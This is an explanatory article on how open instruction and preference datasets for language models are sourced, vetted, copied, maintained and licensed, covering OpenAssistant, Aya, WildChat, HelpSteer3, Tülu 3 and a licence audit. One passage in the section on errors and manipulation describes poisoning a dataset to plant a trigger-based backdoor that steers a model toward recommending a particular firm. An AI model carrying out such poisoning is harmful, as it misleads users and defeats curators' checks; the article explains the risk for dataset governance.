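# Governance of open and crowdsourced instruction datasets

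## What open instruction datasets are and why they are shared infrastructure

An instruction dataset is a collection of prompts paired with answers, which developers use to train a language model to follow requests. A preference dataset holds two or more answers to each prompt, with a ranking or score that shows which is better. Either kind is open when anyone can download the records, usually under a licence that permits training on and republishing them. Companies, universities, non-profits and groups of volunteers all publish such datasets. Many models are trained on the same few datasets, or on new ones assembled from them, so a fault in one dataset can end up in models whose developers never looked at that dataset.

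### From pretraining to preferences

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the developer trains it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue the pattern with similar questions about Germany and Italy, whereas a model with instruction training replies that the capital is Paris.

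That second step is a form of fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the text now consists of prompts and answers in a fixed format. Developers often leave the prompt out of the loss, the measure of prediction error used in training, so the model learns to predict only the answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe others copied, was trained on about 10,000 examples at this step. Tülu 3, an open recipe published in 2024 by the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), used about a million.

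Preference tuning usually comes next. The older method begins with a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a score r. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, note that many preference datasets assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

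P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training the reward model widens the gap in favour of the answer that the judge chose, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. Both methods learn which answer is better only from the label, so swapping "preferred" and "rejected" pushes the model the wrong way. The label also does not guarantee that an answer is true because, as Lambert points out, the preferred answer only has to be better than the alternative.

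Here is one invented record of each type.

| Field | Instruction record | Preference record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Why is the sea salty? Explain it to a ten-year-old. | My old landlord won't return my deposit. What should I do? |
| Answer | Rain washes tiny bits of salt out of rocks, and rivers carry them to the sea. Water evaporates from the sea, but the salt stays behind. | (none) |
| Preferred answer | (none) | Write and ask for an itemised list of deductions. Keep a copy, and go to a tenants' advice service if the reply doesn't satisfy you. |
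| Rejected answer | (none) | File a small claim today. Letters only give the landlord more time. |

Many developers now add reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as math problems. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book about that stage, teams building reasoning models and agents often skip preference tuning and apply reinforcement learning directly to an instruction-tuned model. Preference datasets therefore matter most for conversational models, but instruction data is still the usual starting point for conversational models, reasoning models and agents.

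### Where the records come from

There are four main sources: volunteers, paid or employed writers, donated chat logs, and the output of other models.

Volunteers write and rate messages for a public project, as more than 13,000 people did for OpenAssistant Conversations. They work for free, but they choose whether to take part. Ziems and colleagues warn that open participation tends to favour researchers, AI enthusiasts and people from industrialised countries.

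Paid writers may be crowdworkers, contractors or a company's own staff. This arrangement can make consent and payment clear, but it is expensive. Lambert gives a contract of about $500,000 as an example of a small purchase of human preference data, and adds that vendors' default terms often prohibit open release. So even a buyer who wants to publish the data may have to negotiate for permission.

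Chat logs come from people who have used a model and shared the conversation, though not necessarily to donate it as training data. Users of the site ShareGPT posted ChatGPT conversations they found interesting, and the makers of Vicuna, an early open chat model, used about 70,000 of them as training data. *An Overview of Instruction Tuning Data* cautions that the users may own those conversations. In *Investigating Public Fine-Tuning Datasets*, Ma, Li and Shang (2024) value such logs because they reflect what real users need.

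The cheapest source is another model. A developer gives a strong model a few seed examples and has it write more prompts and answers in the same style. Stanford researchers produced the Alpaca dataset's 52,000 records this way for less than $500. Lambert judges that synthetic generation "has largely won" for instruction data, because strong models now write better answers than most people can provide at scale. Its advantage is less clear for preference data. Synthetic records can carry over the biases of the model that wrote them. They sometimes carry legal restrictions too. For example, OpenAI's terms of use prohibit using its output to develop competing models.

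A dataset often combines several of these sources, and a single record may too. Ma and colleagues classify the prompt and the answer separately. In their scheme, the ShareGPT conversations have human prompts and model answers, so a label such as "human data" may accurately describe only the prompts.

### Hosts, dataset cards and copies

A curator is the person or organisation that decides what enters a dataset and publishes it. Curators need a host, which is a site that stores and serves datasets and models. The company Hugging Face runs the main host, which had 13 million users and more than 500,000 public datasets in 2025, by the company's own count (Hugging Face, 2026).

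Each dataset there may have a dataset card, a text file of documentation that the curator writes and the host displays on the dataset's main page. Hugging Face's *Dataset Cards* recommends that the card describe possible biases, and explains how to add metadata such as licence, language and size. Readers who rely on the card are relying on the curator's own description of the dataset.

In December 2025 Hugging Face introduced a button that duplicates a dataset almost instantly. The company's *Duplicate Datasets* (2025) presented the button as a way to experiment with, modify or extend existing collections. The user chooses the copy's owner, name and visibility, and can then edit the records. Hugging Face's *Next Steps* explains that the site squashes the copy's history into a single entry, so it does not include the log of earlier changes. A slower manual method preserves the history. Curators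 can switch duplication off, and the button does not work on gated datasets, where users must request access.

Corrections to a dataset don't reach copies that people have already made. If a curator deletes 200 wrong answers on Monday, a copy made the Friday before, perhaps under another name, still contains them. The curator also has no full list of users to warn. Hugging Face links a model's page to its training datasets only if the model's publisher has entered them in the model's metadata.

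*Tracing the Roots* (2026) distinguishes wholesale copying, the simplest form of reuse, from fusing material from several datasets and from using old records as seeds from which a model generates new ones. According to *OpenDataArena* (2025), most new open datasets for this stage of training rework existing ones, and data made from scratch is scarce. A record's origin can be lost in the process. TuluDPO, a preference dataset of 272,898 pairs, combines more than seven earlier collections, and *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) notes that it lacks metadata for individual samples. Someone who learns of a fault in one of those collections can't simply filter out the affected rows.

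### The case for calling them infrastructure

Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2020), then at Google, argued in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* that datasets are technical infrastructure, meaning shared components that other people build on and take for granted until something breaks. They traced this neglect to how the field gives credit. Conferences and prizes reward new algorithms, while maintaining datasets is often unpaid work on top of a full job. The low status of dataset work leads to poor documentation, which lowers its status further.

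They wrote before ChatGPT and had mainly benchmark datasets in mind, but the description fits open instruction data well. Research groups often reuse the same datasets. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) trains on Ai2's Dolci datasets and on UltraFeedback, a synthetic preference dataset from 2023. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, considered three public preference datasets as sources of prompts, including HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022. Reuse helps because teams that use the same dataset can compare their results, so each use can add to the dataset's value. Hutchinson and colleagues borrow the phrase "comedy of the commons" for this effect in benchmarks.

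They explain the scarcity of maintainers (those who can change, correct or withdraw a dataset after release) in terms of incentives, but do not count them. Ai2's position gives some idea of how much can depend on a few organisations. It reported more than 50 million downloads of its models and datasets from Hugging Face since spring 2024, though it did not give a separate figure for instruction data. In August 2026, Ai2 (2026) announced that Hugging Face was roughly tripling Ai2's storage, to nearly two petabytes, and exempting its traffic from the standard rate limits. Ai2 also publishes its training data and intermediate checkpoints, so the arrangement covers much of what other researchers need to reproduce its work. Easy access to one of the largest public collections therefore depends partly on terms that a single company grants.

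Problems with a shared dataset also tend to appear far from their source. Anthropic collected the HH-RLHF prompts to make a chat assistant helpful and harmless. Years later, the *Rufus-Air* team trained on the unfiltered prompts, and its model got noticeably worse at coding and at following instructions. The team found the cause by running ablations, which are training runs that differ in one ingredient, and then filtered the prompts. A group with money for only one run would have had a weaker model without knowing why. HH-RLHF may have been sound but poorly suited to a purpose its makers had not planned for, which is common with infrastructure.

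Unlike repairing a road or a power line, repairing a dataset does nothing for the models that have already trained on it. To update those models, their makers have to learn of the repair and then pay for more training.

### Who depends on open data, and who does not

The argument is weaker for the leading companies. Lambert, who has built open models and datasets at Ai2 and Hugging Face, writes that frontier laboratories treat human preference data as a "competitive moat". Public disclosures fit his account. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), which compiles what developers have revealed about their data, lists the ShareGPT conversations for Vicuna but gives the sizes of GPT-4's alignment datasets as undisclosed. Nondisclosure is weak evidence, though, because a company that discloses nothing may still mix open datasets into its private ones. It is safer to conclude that the leading companies could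 do without any particular open dataset than that they use none.

Open-weight models are harder to classify. *Puro-2B* (2026) uses "open-weight" only for models that anyone can download but whose exact training data is unreleased, and "open-recipe" for those that publish their code and either the data or a way to reconstruct it. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) is open-recipe and releases its instruction mixture and preference pairs. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that models disclosing available training data fell from 79.3% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. The figures cover all kinds of training data, and part of the fall reflects a change in what people download, since small models for classifying and searching text dominated the earlier period. Even so, an outsider often cannot tell whether a given dataset went into a popular open-weight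 model.

A group's budget is a good guide to how much it depends on open datasets. Lambert describes open groups as unable to afford preference data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million, and that covers most universities, small firms and many developers of open-weight models. Many newcomers avoid collecting human data by using AI feedback or somebody else's reward model. Those who use somebody else's reward model still depend indirectly on the preference data behind it. *Rufus-Air*, for example, took only prompts from HH-RLHF and used an open reward model for all the scoring, so its standard for a good answer came from whatever preference data had trained that model.

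### Errors, manipulation and contested values

An error is an unintended fault that nearly everyone would recognise once they saw it. Suppose a conversion script swaps the two answers in the deposit record above, so that the dataset marks the annotator's rejected answer as the better one. The curator can compare the published file with the original and correct the swap.

It is sometimes harder to tell whether a record is wrong. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* discarded 207,771 of the 2,152,112 records in Dolci's instruction dataset, nearly a tenth, because the messages field was missing or invalid or a turn had no content. Some of those records may be broken, but others may be valid in a format that allows empty turns, for instance when a model calls a tool instead of writing text.

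A contributor might deliberately manipulate a dataset by submitting several hundred sensible answers about tenancy, a few dozen of which recommend one law firm whenever the prompt mentions a particular town. Inserting training examples to make a model misbehave is called poisoning. If the model learned to recommend the firm only when a prompt mentioned the town, it would have a backdoor, meaning a behaviour that appears only with a specific cue. A reviewer who reads the records one at a time may see nothing wrong with any of them.

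A record that reflects a contested choice of values may contain no error. In the deposit record, a polite letter ranks above an immediate claim in court. An annotator who has lost money to a landlord could reasonably reverse that order, and no fact settles which ranking is right. Ziems and colleagues observe that ideas of helpfulness and harm vary with culture and context, while many preference judgments come from a very small pool of annotators. What the model learns therefore depends on which annotators the curator happened to ask.

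The same reversed label could have any of these causes, and a curator may not be able to tell which from the record alone. The remedy for a script error is a corrected file, for sabotage a search through everything that contributor submitted, and for disagreement an open account of who did the ranking. A curator who treats disagreement as error and removes it also removes the minority's opinion from the data. Lambert notes that later stages of training can make up for some noise in the instruction data, so not every fault reaches the user.

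### What governance covers

Governance here means deciding what enters a dataset, how it changes, when it is withdrawn, on what terms people may use it and who pays for it, as well as who makes these decisions. Hutchinson and colleagues propose that every dataset have a maintenance plan, which sets out how its keepers will detect stale data and fix errors. The plan names four roles: maintainer, funder, bug filer and data contester. The data contester role is unusual because it is for someone who objects to what a dataset contains, rather than someone who has found a broken row.

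A contribution must pass vetting before it enters a dataset. A curator who merges seven older datasets also inherits the checks used for each, whether or not they were good. Correcting a dataset after release requires someone with the authority to change the files and a way to tell users which version they have. Withdrawing a dataset from its original page is simple, but withdrawal is much harder once copies exist. A full recall also includes notifying the people who used the faulty version. Licensing covers what users may do with the records and whether the curator had the right to offer them, which is uncertain for scraped conversations and some model output.

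Funding gets the least attention, but the other decisions depend on it. Somebody has to read complaints and prepare a corrected version long after the dataset's paper is published. The sample metadata block in the host's guide to dataset cards has entries for language, name, tags, licence and task type, but none for a maintainer or funder.

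## Who makes the datasets and how contributions are checked

Builders of open instruction datasets check contributions in very different ways. One project required three strangers to review an answer before including it, while another may have included employees' answers that nobody else had read. Most of what outsiders know about these checks comes from the builders' own papers, dataset cards and interviews. OpenAssistant Conversations has the most detailed public record, including the settings of the software that assigned the work.

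### OpenAssistant, from prompt to ranking

OpenAssistant was a volunteer project to build an open alternative to ChatGPT, with legal support from the German non-profit LAION. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,000 volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks on the project's website. The first release contained 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. Models wrote 8,576 of the messages, and people wrote the rest.

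The project stored conversations as trees. An opening prompt could have several competing replies, each reply could lead to a further question, and any path from the opening prompt down through the tree was a complete conversation. The website handed out one small task at a time, so a volunteer who left after five minutes had still contributed something usable. A tree passed through five stages:

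1. A volunteer wrote an opening prompt. So many people liked this task that the site held a lottery to decide which prompts to continue. In the first release, 52,159 of the 66,497 trees were single prompts still waiting in that lottery.
2. Other volunteers labelled the prompt and could reject it.
3. Volunteers extended the conversation, playing either the assistant or the person asking.
4. Others labelled each new reply.
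5. Others ranked the competing assistant replies from best to worst.

Reviewers did most of the vetting by labelling messages. They first marked whether a message was spam, meaning text unrelated to the conversation or obvious trolling. They then marked any breach of the guidelines, such as hate speech, sexual content, private personal details or the wrong language, and could also rate qualities such as creativity and politeness on a five-point scale. If several users marked a message as spam, the software removed it. Breaches of the guidelines went to human moderators.

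Kilcher and colleagues publish the settings for this process but note that the values changed during collection. Each opening prompt and reply needed three reviews, with an acceptance threshold of 0.6. If this is the share of favourable reviews, two out of three were enough. Reviewers always saw the full set of questions for opening prompts and assistant replies, but for only about one in ten follow-up prompts. The software deleted a reply that collected more than four red flags, and it halted a tree if more than 25 people declined to answer the same message.

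Under the guidelines, volunteers playing the assistant were to present only information they could back up with credible sources. Volunteers reviewing replies were to research whether each one was accurate or skip it. Those ranking replies were to put accuracy and helpfulness first, ignore length, and place "I don't know" below a correct answer but above a wrong one.

Points and leaderboards encouraged people to follow these rules. The site held back a large part of the points for a reply until other users had judged it, and took points away for spam. This gave volunteers a reason to write answers their peers would like, which were not necessarily correct. Moderators also had a private "Trollboard", which ranked users by the complaints and down-votes they had received. From there a moderator could delete a single message or everything a user had written.

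In early 2023, ChatGPT created a new problem because volunteers could paste in its answers to earn points. The project banned people it caught doing this, deleted their contributions, and searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model". Volunteers could evade that search by deleting one sentence, and Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that some ChatGPT text probably remains in the dataset.

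The ban covered the OpenAssistant dataset but not the models that the project trained. About a third of one model's training data came from OpenAssistant's own records. The rest included Databricks' Dolly dataset and half of Vicuna's ChatGPT conversations, so despite its own elaborate checks, the project also relied on those of other groups.

### Merging three volunteers' rankings

Volunteers often disagreed about which reply was best, so the project required three rankings and merged them. It used a variant of ranked pairs, a voting method that the economist Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987. Suppose three volunteers rank answers A, B and C to the same question (the votes here are invented):

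| Volunteer | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | A | C |
| 3 | A | C | B |

The method first splits the rankings into pairs and counts how many volunteers preferred each answer in each pair. All three volunteers put A above C, two put A above B, and two put B above C.

It then accepts these results one at a time, strongest first, and skips any that would contradict those already accepted. It accepts "A beats C" first, with three votes, then "A beats B" and "B beats C", with two each. None of these contradict each other, so the merged ranking is A, B, C, although only the first volunteer chose that order.

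Contradictions arise when preferences run in a circle. Suppose three volunteers rank three replies A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The method has to drop one of these results, but they are equally strong. Dropping the last gives the ranking A, B, C, while dropping the first gives B, C, A. With three voters and three replies, a circle always produces this tie, and Kilcher and colleagues do not give a rule for breaking it. Such ties would have been rarer in practice than this example suggests, because the published settings capped replies at two per message, and merging rankings of two replies is a simple majority vote.

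The merged rank also hides how close the vote was. A reply that wins by three votes to none and one that wins by two to one both rank first. A reward model trained only on the ranks would treat the two cases alike.

### After collection ended

The project's founder, Yannic Kilcher, announced its end in a video on 24 October 2023, nine months after collection began. According to Willison's summary in *OpenAssistant is Completed*, the organisers considered the dataset a success because other teams were training on it, but could no longer justify the effort of running the servers and the moderation teams. That effort went into checking new contributions, so it ended when contributions stopped.

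Another release followed, which LAION calls the final one. Its dataset card, OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*, gives a cut-off date of 5 November 2023. By then volunteers had finished 13,854 trees. The shutdown left several thousand conversations partway through vetting, with 4,319 opening prompts still awaiting review and 3,102 trees still growing. Moderators had halted 3,089 trees, and 1,708 had ended because of low quality.

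The curators also published a separate file of 19,296 messages that reviewers had rejected or moderators had deleted. Few curators release rejected data, and this file lets outsiders see what the checks kept out. According to the dataset card, a frequent reason for deletion was a wrong language tag.

The same card describes the main file, with 135,174 messages, as free of spam and deleted messages, but its statistics for that file count 4,376 deleted messages. The version that most people would load, already split into training and validation sets, has the same total number of messages. A maintainer could clear up the discrepancy in a few minutes. Each record has a field for deletion that users can filter on, but someone who trusts the description may train on messages that moderators had removed.

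It is unclear who would correct this, because the card lists a Discord server, a GitHub repository and a shared LAION email address as contacts but no named maintainer. In October 2025, the Hugging Face file listing for OpenAssistant's *oasst2* showed only two uploads in the data folder, both almost two years old.

Outsiders can propose changes to a dataset on the host, but only someone with write access can accept them. On 1 June 2023 a user submitted a change to the first release's card that would have removed 35 lines and added one (Romabry (2023), in *Update README.md*). The user gave no explanation, and one of the project's developers closed the proposal the same day, also without explanation.

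Another user opened a thread about wrong language tags and reported that a data file seemed malformed (Hugging Face's *Language tags incorrect*). Python gives the error message in the thread when someone reads a file with one record per line as a single document, so the file may have been fine. Someone who knows the data still has to be available to explain this to users.

### Other ways to recruit contributors

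Super-NaturalInstructions, published in 2022, collected whole tasks from volunteers instead of single messages. A contributor wrote instructions for a task, such as classifying the tone of a review, and attached examples, often converted from an existing research dataset. The collection grew to 1,616 tasks. Contributors submitted them on GitHub, a site for collaborating on software. An automatic test checked the format, then one or two other contributors read the instructions and asked for revisions, typically over several rounds. Crowdworkers also gave their opinion on clarity.

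This kind of review leaves a public record of who objected to a task and what changed as a result. But reviewers concentrated on whether the instructions were clear more than on whether the answers were correct. A single task could come with thousands of examples, and their answers were only as good as the dataset they came from.

In March and April 2023, thousands of employees at Databricks, a data software company, wrote about 15,000 prompts and answers for the Dolly dataset. The company ran a contest to encourage them and told them not to use generative AI or copy from the web, except from Wikipedia for some categories. Unlike an anonymous volunteer project, an employer can be sure who its contributors are and that it has the right to publish what they write. Databricks warns that the data may contain typing errors and factual mistakes, and its documentation describes no systematic second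 review of the answers.

The Aya project recruited volunteers to cover languages that most instruction datasets neglect. Cohere For AI, the research arm of the company Cohere, organised about 3,000 people, who wrote prompts and answers, edited existing ones and rated one another's work. The resulting dataset has roughly 204,000 records in 65 languages. Finding several reviewers for a record is harder in a language with a handful of active volunteers than in a widely spoken one, and organisers who don't read the language can't review the record themselves.

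One of the organisers told Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), for *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, that they ran the same meeting in four time zones and used whatever platforms volunteers used, including WhatsApp. After releasing its models, the team also built a website to keep collecting language data. This differs from how OpenAssistant handled the end of its project, and it means that new contributions still have to be checked.

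### Donated conversations

WildChat collects real conversations with ChatGPT. Its researchers offered the public free access through a website, and in exchange users agreed to let them record and publish what they typed. Nobody judges in advance whether a conversation is worth including. The checks, which are mostly automatic, remove personal details and flag toxic content but don't assess whether ChatGPT's answers were correct.

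*The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) describes a browser extension that lets people donate conversations from several chat sites. The plugin records by default, and a banner at the top of the page reminds users that it is recording and lets them pause it. Conversations stay on the user's computer for 24 hours, during which the user can read, rate or delete them. The plugin then uploads the remaining conversations. A script tries to remove names, addresses and phone numbers, and the researchers look over each new version of the dataset by hand before publishing it.

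A donor can also ask to withdraw their conversations later by filling in a contact form and giving the random user ID that the plugin assigned to them at installation. The ID shows that the conversations are theirs. There are no accounts or passwords, so a donor who has lost the ID may struggle to prove this. People can use the same form to report someone else's conversation, for instance if it contains private information about them.

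Don-Yehiya and colleagues warn donors that once a version is public, somebody has very likely saved a copy. Donors can therefore withdraw a conversation completely during the first 24 hours, but once it has been published, they can withdraw it only from later releases.

The rule covers only conversations the plugin gathers. Most of the 2.3 million conversations in the wider ShareLM collection come from older datasets, including WildChat and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which the team converted to a common format. For those, Don-Yehiya and colleagues "assume no responsibility" and refer users to the original sources for licences. Rows in the collection may therefore have passed entirely different checks, and users have to look at the source field to know which.

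### Paid annotators

The chipmaker NVIDIA used a large budget to build HelpSteer3-Preference. More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions compared pairs of answers from 17 models (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Two contractors, Scale AI and Translated, recruited and managed the annotators, who needed a relevant degree for science questions, work experience in software for code, and fluency for the multilingual part. The prompts came from WildChat and ShareGPT, whose conversations were shared by people who weren't paid for them.

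Three to five annotators independently rated each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice. They could search the web but not use a language model. If any annotator marked both answers as invalid, Wang and colleagues dropped the pair.

They removed disagreement among annotators by keeping only the three closest scores for each pair of answers. If those three differed by more than two points, they discarded the pair. Otherwise, they took the average. For example, if five annotators gave −2, −2, −1, 1 and 3, they would keep the first three scores and round the average, about −1.7, to −2. That final score suggests a clear win for the first answer, though two of the five annotators preferred the second.

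Wang and colleagues report high agreement among the dataset's annotators, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They credit strict recruitment, quality control and the filtering. But deleting outlying scores before measuring agreement raises the result, so the figure does not show how often the annotators agreed before the filtering.

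The choice of contractor may also affect ratings. Scale AI's annotators tended to strongly prefer one answer, while Translated's tended to rate the two about equal. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two firms may have trained annotators differently, but the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, with answers closer in quality. Because each firm handled different material, the data cannot separate the two explanations.

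Some curators save the money and have a model do the judging, as the makers of UltraFeedback did with GPT-4.

### A laboratory selecting from other people's data

Ai2's researchers assembled the Tülu 3 mixture themselves and did not take open contributions. They chose existing datasets, generated new records with models to fill the gaps, and used trial training runs to decide what to keep. The mixture includes 100,000 records each from Aya and WildChat, and about 7,000 conversations from OpenAssistant.

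The team vetted whole datasets more than single records. It checked licences and whether each source improved the model's test scores. It also searched for benchmark contamination (test questions in the training data) by looking for overlapping runs of eight tokens. These checks catch problems that a volunteer reading one message would never notice, but they are likely to miss a few hundred wrong answers in a source that helps on average.

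Three reviewers may have approved an OpenAssistant volunteer's answer in 2023, and Ai2 may then have selected it for Tülu 3 in 2024. The volunteer had no part in Ai2's decision and probably never heard of it. Ai2 followed Tülu 3 with the larger Dolci datasets, released with its Olmo 3 models in November 2025.

### The projects compared

The table lists who holds the authority in each case. "Can change the data" means the published original, since anyone may edit a copy.

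| Dataset | Who may contribute | Who checks | What they check | Who can change the data | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Any volunteer | Other volunteers, then moderators | Spam, guidelines, quality, ranking of replies | Holders of the project's account | Closed; final data from November 2023 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | Anyone, through GitHub | An automatic test, other contributors, crowdworkers | Format and clarity of instructions | Maintainers of Ai2's repository | Published 2022 |
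| Dolly | Databricks employees | No systematic second review described | Rules for writers on sources and AI use | Databricks | One-off collection, spring 2023 |
| Aya | Volunteers who speak the language | Other volunteers | Quality of prompts and answers | Cohere's research arm | Published 2024; separate site for later collection |
| WildChat | Users of a free chatbot | Mostly software | Personal details, toxicity | Ai2 | First million chats end April 2024; larger edition 2025 |
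| ShareLM plugin | Anyone who installs it | The donor, a script, the researchers | Privacy, general quality | The researchers, through a personal account | Designed for periodic updates |
| HelpSteer3 | Annotators hired by two contractors | Contractors and NVIDIA | Qualifications, validity, agreement | NVIDIA | Published March 2025 |
| Tülu 3 and Dolci | Ai2 researchers, using others' data | The same researchers | Licences, test overlap, effect on scores | Ai2 | Published 2024 and 2025 |

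Thousands of people could add to OpenAssistant or Aya before release, but only a handful can change the published files. Ai2 hosts three of the eight entries, so control over corrections is concentrated there, as downloads are. ShareLM, by contrast, is hosted in one researcher's own Hugging Face account, and its upkeep may depend on what that person does next.

### Who decides, according to the developers

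To study power in open language model projects, which papers describe less well than procedures, Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects. They started with the 250 most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face that met certain conditions for reuse, and chose from these based on downloads and discussion activity. This produced hardly any community projects, so they added several they already knew, which supplied 11 of the 17 interviewees. Most interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes. One researcher coded each transcript by theme, a second reviewed the codes, and the interviewees had a chance to check the results.

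The researchers sorted the projects into five types: those led by one company, those led by one research institute, those led by several institutes, grassroots projects backed by a non-profit, and grassroots projects backed by a company. Even in the grassroots projects, a small core usually kept the final say. An interviewee from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, said the group valued community input on its most widely used software but that "we are the decision makers". Thousands of people relied on that software, and a careless change could break their work. EleutherAI let volunteers run newer projects much more freely.

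BigScience, which built the BLOOM model with more than 1,000 volunteers, spread decisions across working groups, but the chief science officer of Hugging Face had final authority. The EleutherAI interviewee thought that BigScience's committees took a long time to reach compromises. The interviewee was outside the project's leadership and may have judged it harshly, but the complaint suggests that sharing control slows decisions.

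Aya is harder to classify because its sponsor was the non-profit arm of a company. Linåker and colleagues first class it as a grassroots project with a non-profit sponsor, and later in the same paper as one with a company sponsor. Both descriptions are partly right, but the difference matters for a dataset's future because a company can close or redirect such an arm when its priorities change.

Developers mostly worked in-house during the stage where instruction and preference data matter most, and sharing finished datasets was one of the few forms of collaboration. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence told the researchers that outside developers had used its Infinity Instruct dataset to train more than 130 models within three months. This was collaboration only in a loose sense, because those developers had no say in how the academy vetted the data.

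Some interviewees spoke about the difficulty of keeping projects going. Masakhane, a grassroots group for African languages, decided to hire a community manager because volunteers moved on when their jobs or lives changed. A developer at Ant Group said many open AI projects disappear after a month or two. OpenAssistant lasted nine months.

Linåker and colleagues call it striking that interviewees hardly mentioned safety, apart from copyright and licensing. This is weak evidence that the projects ignored safety, because the interview guide covered collaboration, motives and governance, and people tend to talk about what they are asked.

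The study has other limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. They interviewed developers but not ordinary contributors, who might disagree about who holds power. They studied successful, well-known projects and none that collapsed. Interviewees may also have remembered their own arrangements as tidier than they were. One of the four authors works at Hugging Face, whose projects are among those studied. Because the study focused on models, the interviews contain little about who may correct a dataset.

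### Whether the checks happened, and whether they worked

A published procedure describes only how reviewers were supposed to work. OpenAssistant comes closest to proving that its reviewers did the work, because each message in the final release includes the number of reviews it received and the number of votes for each label. Anyone can count how many messages had three reviews. But these counts don't show whether a reviewer looked up the facts, as the guidelines required, or clicked through quickly to collect the points.

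Other claims come with less evidence to check. Wang and colleagues say that both contractors took several measures to stop annotators from using language models, but they don't say what these were or how many annotators broke the rule. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested their plugin on ten people, who found it easy to install and use, but this test didn't measure how many names the anonymisation script misses.

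Kilcher and colleagues tried to measure whether moderation worked. They ran Detoxify, a program that scores text for toxicity, on 3,422 deleted messages and 71,359 that were kept. Deleted messages scored higher on average in every category. The average obscenity score was about 2.0% for deleted messages and 0.6% for the rest. They concluded that moderation was effective.

The comparison supports only the claim that the messages moderators removed were more toxic on average than those they kept. If the scores were accurate probabilities, the deleted group would contain about 67 obscene messages and the retained group about 410, because it is much larger. Much of the 410 may come from tiny scores on harmless text, so it can't be used to estimate how many obscene messages moderators missed. But the averages don't rule out a large number of misses either. Toxicity scores also don't measure factual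 errors, which the guidelines treated as the most important fault.

In a survey of 270 OpenAssistant contributors, about 59% agreed that the messages they rated were of really high quality, 11% disagreed, and the rest were neutral. The project recruited respondents through its Discord server, where its most committed members were likely to be. Wang and colleagues rated the dataset's quality as poor, citing limited quality controls. They were introducing a rival dataset, and their rating also reflects how much models had improved since 2023.

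A more direct test would be to add messages with known faults to the review queue and count how many passed. Kilcher and colleagues report no such trial, and the queue has been closed since 2023. Researchers can still check the answers in a sample of the published records.

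## Audits of licences, documentation and ancestry

A dataset's builders can describe their own checks, but they often know little about the history of the material they reused or how others later used their work. Since 2023, outside researchers have audited thousands of datasets at once to fill these gaps. Some compare the licences that hosts display with those the creators chose, and others trace which datasets were derived from which. Most of these audits rely more on papers, dataset cards and code repositories than on the records in the datasets.

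### The 2023 licence audit

Copyright gives the creator of a work the exclusive right to copy and adapt it. A licence gives other people some of those rights, usually with conditions. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow almost any use, as long as anyone who passes the work on keeps its copyright notice and the licence text. Share-alike licences require adaptations to carry the same licence, and non-commercial licences rule out commercial use.

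The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of lawyers and machine learning researchers, carried out the first extensive audit of licences on fine-tuning data. Its paper, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), examined 1,858 datasets from 44 popular collections, including Alpaca, Dolly, OpenAssistant and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The journal version, *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari and Chen, 2024), appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

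The auditors traced each licence by hand:

1. They gathered every licence statement they could find on GitHub, on Hugging Face, on the research index Papers with Code, in the dataset's paper and in the collection that included it.
2. They looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data itself. A licence for the accompanying code did not count, and neither did a Hugging Face label that somebody else had added.
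3. They recorded the type of licence, or "unspecified" if they found none.
4. They noted whether it limited commercial use, required credit or had a share-alike clause. If a dataset had several licences, they applied the strictest.

The table compares their results with the labels on Hugging Face at the time. It combines the audit's non-commercial and academic-only categories under "restricted".

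| Auditors' category | Datasets | Labelled commercial on Hugging Face | No licence on Hugging Face | Labelled restricted on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use allowed | 856 | 176 | 677 | 3 |
| No licence found | 570 | 164 | 395 | 11 |
| Restricted | 432 | 122 | 217 | 93 |
| Total | 1,858 | 462 | 1,289 | 107 |

Mahari and colleagues reported that hosting sites omitted more than 70% of licences and had error rates above 50%. The omission rate was 69% on Hugging Face, 70% on Papers with Code and 72% on GitHub. The auditors reduced the rate to 31% by searching further.

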